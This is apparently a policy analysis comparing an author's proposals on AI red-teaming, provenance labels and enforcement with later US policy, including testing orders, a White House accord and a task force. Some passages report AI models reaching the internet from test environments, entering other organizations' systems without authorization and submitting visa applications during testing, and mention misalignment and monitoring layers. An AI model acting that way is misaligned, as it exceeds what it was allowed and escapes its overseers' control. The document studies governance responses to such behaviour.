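The ratings are judgments by Mitch and colleagues based on other industries, so they are better as a guide to the trade-offs than as a forecast. By these ratings, the choice depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become and whether market incentives are enough to address that danger. Someone who expects catastrophic harm should accept the burden of government enforcement.

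Chandra's plan for images would move from the bottom of the table toward the top, with companies and NIST first developing standards together and Congress later making them binding. Her view of voluntary commitments is hard to reconcile with stopping at self-regulation. CSET favors light-touch measures for now because comprehensive legislation may be years away. That is a good reason to start with cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation is enough.

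Strict rules could also keep small firms out. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to a developer's risk and capacity, and their toughest option applies only to high-risk models. This would protect most small companies, but not one that built a very capable model. Perhaps it shouldn't protect that company, because its model would be just as useful to a thief as a large company's.

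### Who writes the rules, and what they miss

Large firms are already trying to shape the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a blueprint for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write the contents of several state AI laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Much of the early press coverage was about why OpenAI had written it. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had praised a proposal for a new AI standards group from their rival Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

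*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically. It argues that they have replaced established safety methods with vague ones that lower the bar for military uses of AI. Security-focused rules are especially open to this criticism because secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to check.

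A proposal can be good even if a company has a stake in it, and a stronger CAISI could also find more flaws in OpenAI's models. Anthropic, another large lab, says that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone" because only governments can set binding rules for everyone. But companies know far more about their models than regulators do, so they will have influence even if nobody intends it. Chandra's working group would include civil society, which helps only if those members can see the evidence and have the expertise to question it. She would also leave the details of provenance features to technology companies, which is reasonable for designing a label, though letting companies set the pass mark in a safety test would be much riskier.

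Rules for American labs also don't cover adversaries who use other models. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that besides testing private products, the US must study what its most dangerous enemies can do with frontier AI. It adds that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, create special risks. Sharing red-team findings would still help, since a weakness or an attack found in one model may appear in others.

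A focus on security can also miss harm that no adversary caused. Chandra's own paper describes many examples. Image generators sexualize women and show men in professional jobs because their training data does, and the workers who label the data can add their own biases. A reporting form limited to who attacked the model and how would leave out these problems. It would also leave out misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. CNAS (2026) warns that misalignment can arise from training "without any adversary involved" and may get worse as systems become more capable.

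The simplest remedy is to require labs to report harmful results, whether or not anyone intended them. Testers also have to look for those results, and specialists in hacking or biology may not notice that the model's pictures of a "Mexican person" always include a sombrero. Some testers should therefore be people the model is likely to misrepresent.

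## How later US policy compares

No source shows that Chandra's RAND paper influenced later US policy. Some of that policy resembles her proposals, but these ideas were common in 2024, so others could have reached them without her. The only later document she certainly worked on is NIST's November 2024 report on synthetic content.

### NIST's report on synthetic content

NIST wrote the report to meet an assignment in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers detectors and two ways to record provenance, watermarks and metadata (information attached to a file). Chandra and colleagues suggest combining methods, which would partly make up for platforms that strip provenance information. A hidden watermark will probably survive when a picture moves between platforms, and signed metadata can carry more detail for anyone who still receives it.

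The report says that none of these tools is a complete solution, that researchers have not fully examined how well many of them work, and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. A label can also create false trust, since a genuine photograph with perfect provenance still misleads people if someone presents it out of context.

One chapter covers how to test watermarks, metadata and detectors. Another covers ways to stop image generators from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. The methods are filtering training data, prompts and finished images; hashing confirmed material; tracking provenance; and red-teaming, which gets about two pages. Chandra's RAND paper had discussed all of these, though they were standard methods by then.

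Nothing in the report binds companies. It leaves regulation out of scope, though it notes that regulation may be important. Chandra had wanted NIST's standards to become law, and the report, a survey of existing standards and research gaps, is at most the first step toward that.

### The duty to report red-team results

Biden's order was already in force when Chandra published her paper, and it went further on red-teaming than her proposals. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers of the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their models from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done to improve those results.

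NIST was supposed to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, the duty required companies to report only the tests they had chosen to run, on dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, so a lab that barely tested would have had little to report. The Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the only general federal duty on AI labs to report red-team results.

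### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Government testing continued after the revocation because it was based on agreements with companies. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

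The Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI still tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The firm traces this process to the Biden administration.

The Congressional Research Service, however, describes a shift in emphasis from safety, such as giving AI human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The new emphasis fits the part of Chandra's work that starts with malicious users. But the harms she wrote about most, such as disinformation and sexual images of real people, are not among CAISI's three main subjects.

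### How testing works under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, government agencies develop a classified benchmark to identify models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.

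If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. For example, a lab that planned to give a model to several banks on May 1 could let the government test it from April 1. The banks could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before its public release.

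The benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Government testers could use the 30 days for red-teaming, but the order, unlike Biden's, doesn't mention it.

NIST also has a smaller role than Chandra wanted. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and NIST is one of several bodies they consult. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations, so NIST could have more influence in practice than the order suggests.

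The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily use it to coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute patches. Like a hash database, it lets one organization's discovery protect many others. It is meant for software flaws such as a bug in a hospital's records system, so a conventional flaw in an AI product might qualify, but a prompt worded to get around a model's restrictions probably would not.

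### Voluntary, or a license in practice?

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press reports that both the May draft and the final order explicitly forbid that approach. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. The review period is also shorter than the 90 days officials had considered.

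An analysis on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, argues that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how many processes it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window.

The order does not legally require a license, so a company can release a powerful model without asking the NSA and not violate it. But officials can punish a refusal without a licensing law, since the government is a large customer and can open investigations. Whether they would do so cannot be determined from the order's text.

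Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. The government finished the testing framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House still had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

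A day earlier, 28 groups had asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure. It warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source labs and help big firms capture their regulator. It also argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write good law.

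The groups are right about the structure. Publishing the exact hacking tests could help developers game them, but publishing what happens to a company that declines would not. Chandra's case for transparency reporting also applies, because outsiders can't tell whether the testing changes anything.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The two-page agreement calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models stay aligned, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator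 should assess it independently. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. The accord therefore covers models that misbehave even when no adversary is involved, which a strict security approach could miss.

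The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, whereas Chandra wanted Congress to act.

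According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed that each would form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any audit is complete.

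Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from strict rules on who may do the work, but the question is a good one because each company hires its own auditor, who may depend on it for fees and access. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor published what the company let it test and which problems remained.

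### Reporting incidents to the task force

In October, the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. It first told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Gold called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

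According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Of all the later federal plans, this comes closest to sharing red-team findings, but it would help other labs only if the government passed the warnings on. The task force's leaders said that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules came up at its first official meeting, on October 15. The task force gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

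Chandra's working group would have included civil society as well as government and industry. Government officials lead the task force, and the accord encourages the companies to meet among themselves to set standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, expects these meetings to produce a self-regulatory organization. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. He would admit public-interest groups and companies that use frontier AI to the organization, and let them appeal to a government overseer if it rejected their advice.

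His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and has public-interest directors on its board. Federal law requires most brokers to belong, so they can't simply leave, and the authority can fine or expel them. An AI organization without a similar law would have much less power over a member that broke the rules.

### Where binding rules exist

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, addresses one of Chandra's main subjects. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. Chandra wanted a similar role for the FTC, but she also wanted it to pursue businesses that profit from making the images, whereas the act targets the people who publish them and the platforms that host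 them. She also wanted Congress to require regular public reports from large platforms.

The binding rules for frontier models come mainly from states. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines for violations. New York has also passed frontier-model legislation. These laws may not last, because according to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

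The table compares federal policy in early December 2026 with Chandra's proposals. She made no known proposal on external testing, so the row on that topic instead uses the reconstructed argument for security-focused rules.

| Area | Proposal | Federal policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | Outsiders test models before release | CAISI and the NSA can test models if companies agree, and six companies have promised to hire auditors | Toward, but the new audits exist only on paper |
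| Information sharing | A working group that includes civil society, and public reports by platforms | Trump ended the duty to report red-team results, and the task force plans a new reporting system | Away, with a partial return on paper |
| Standards | NIST leads, companies test drafts and Congress makes the results law | NIST surveyed methods for synthetic content, and AI companies will set their own minimum standards for safety controls | Away from government standards |
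| Enforcement | Binding law and FTC investigations | The FTC enforces the removal of intimate images, but the frontier testing order and the accord carry no penalties | Toward for intimate images, away for frontier models |

The rating for standards is the most debatable, because the companies may well write good ones. But they can drop their own standards when they become inconvenient, which Chandra's plan would not have allowed.
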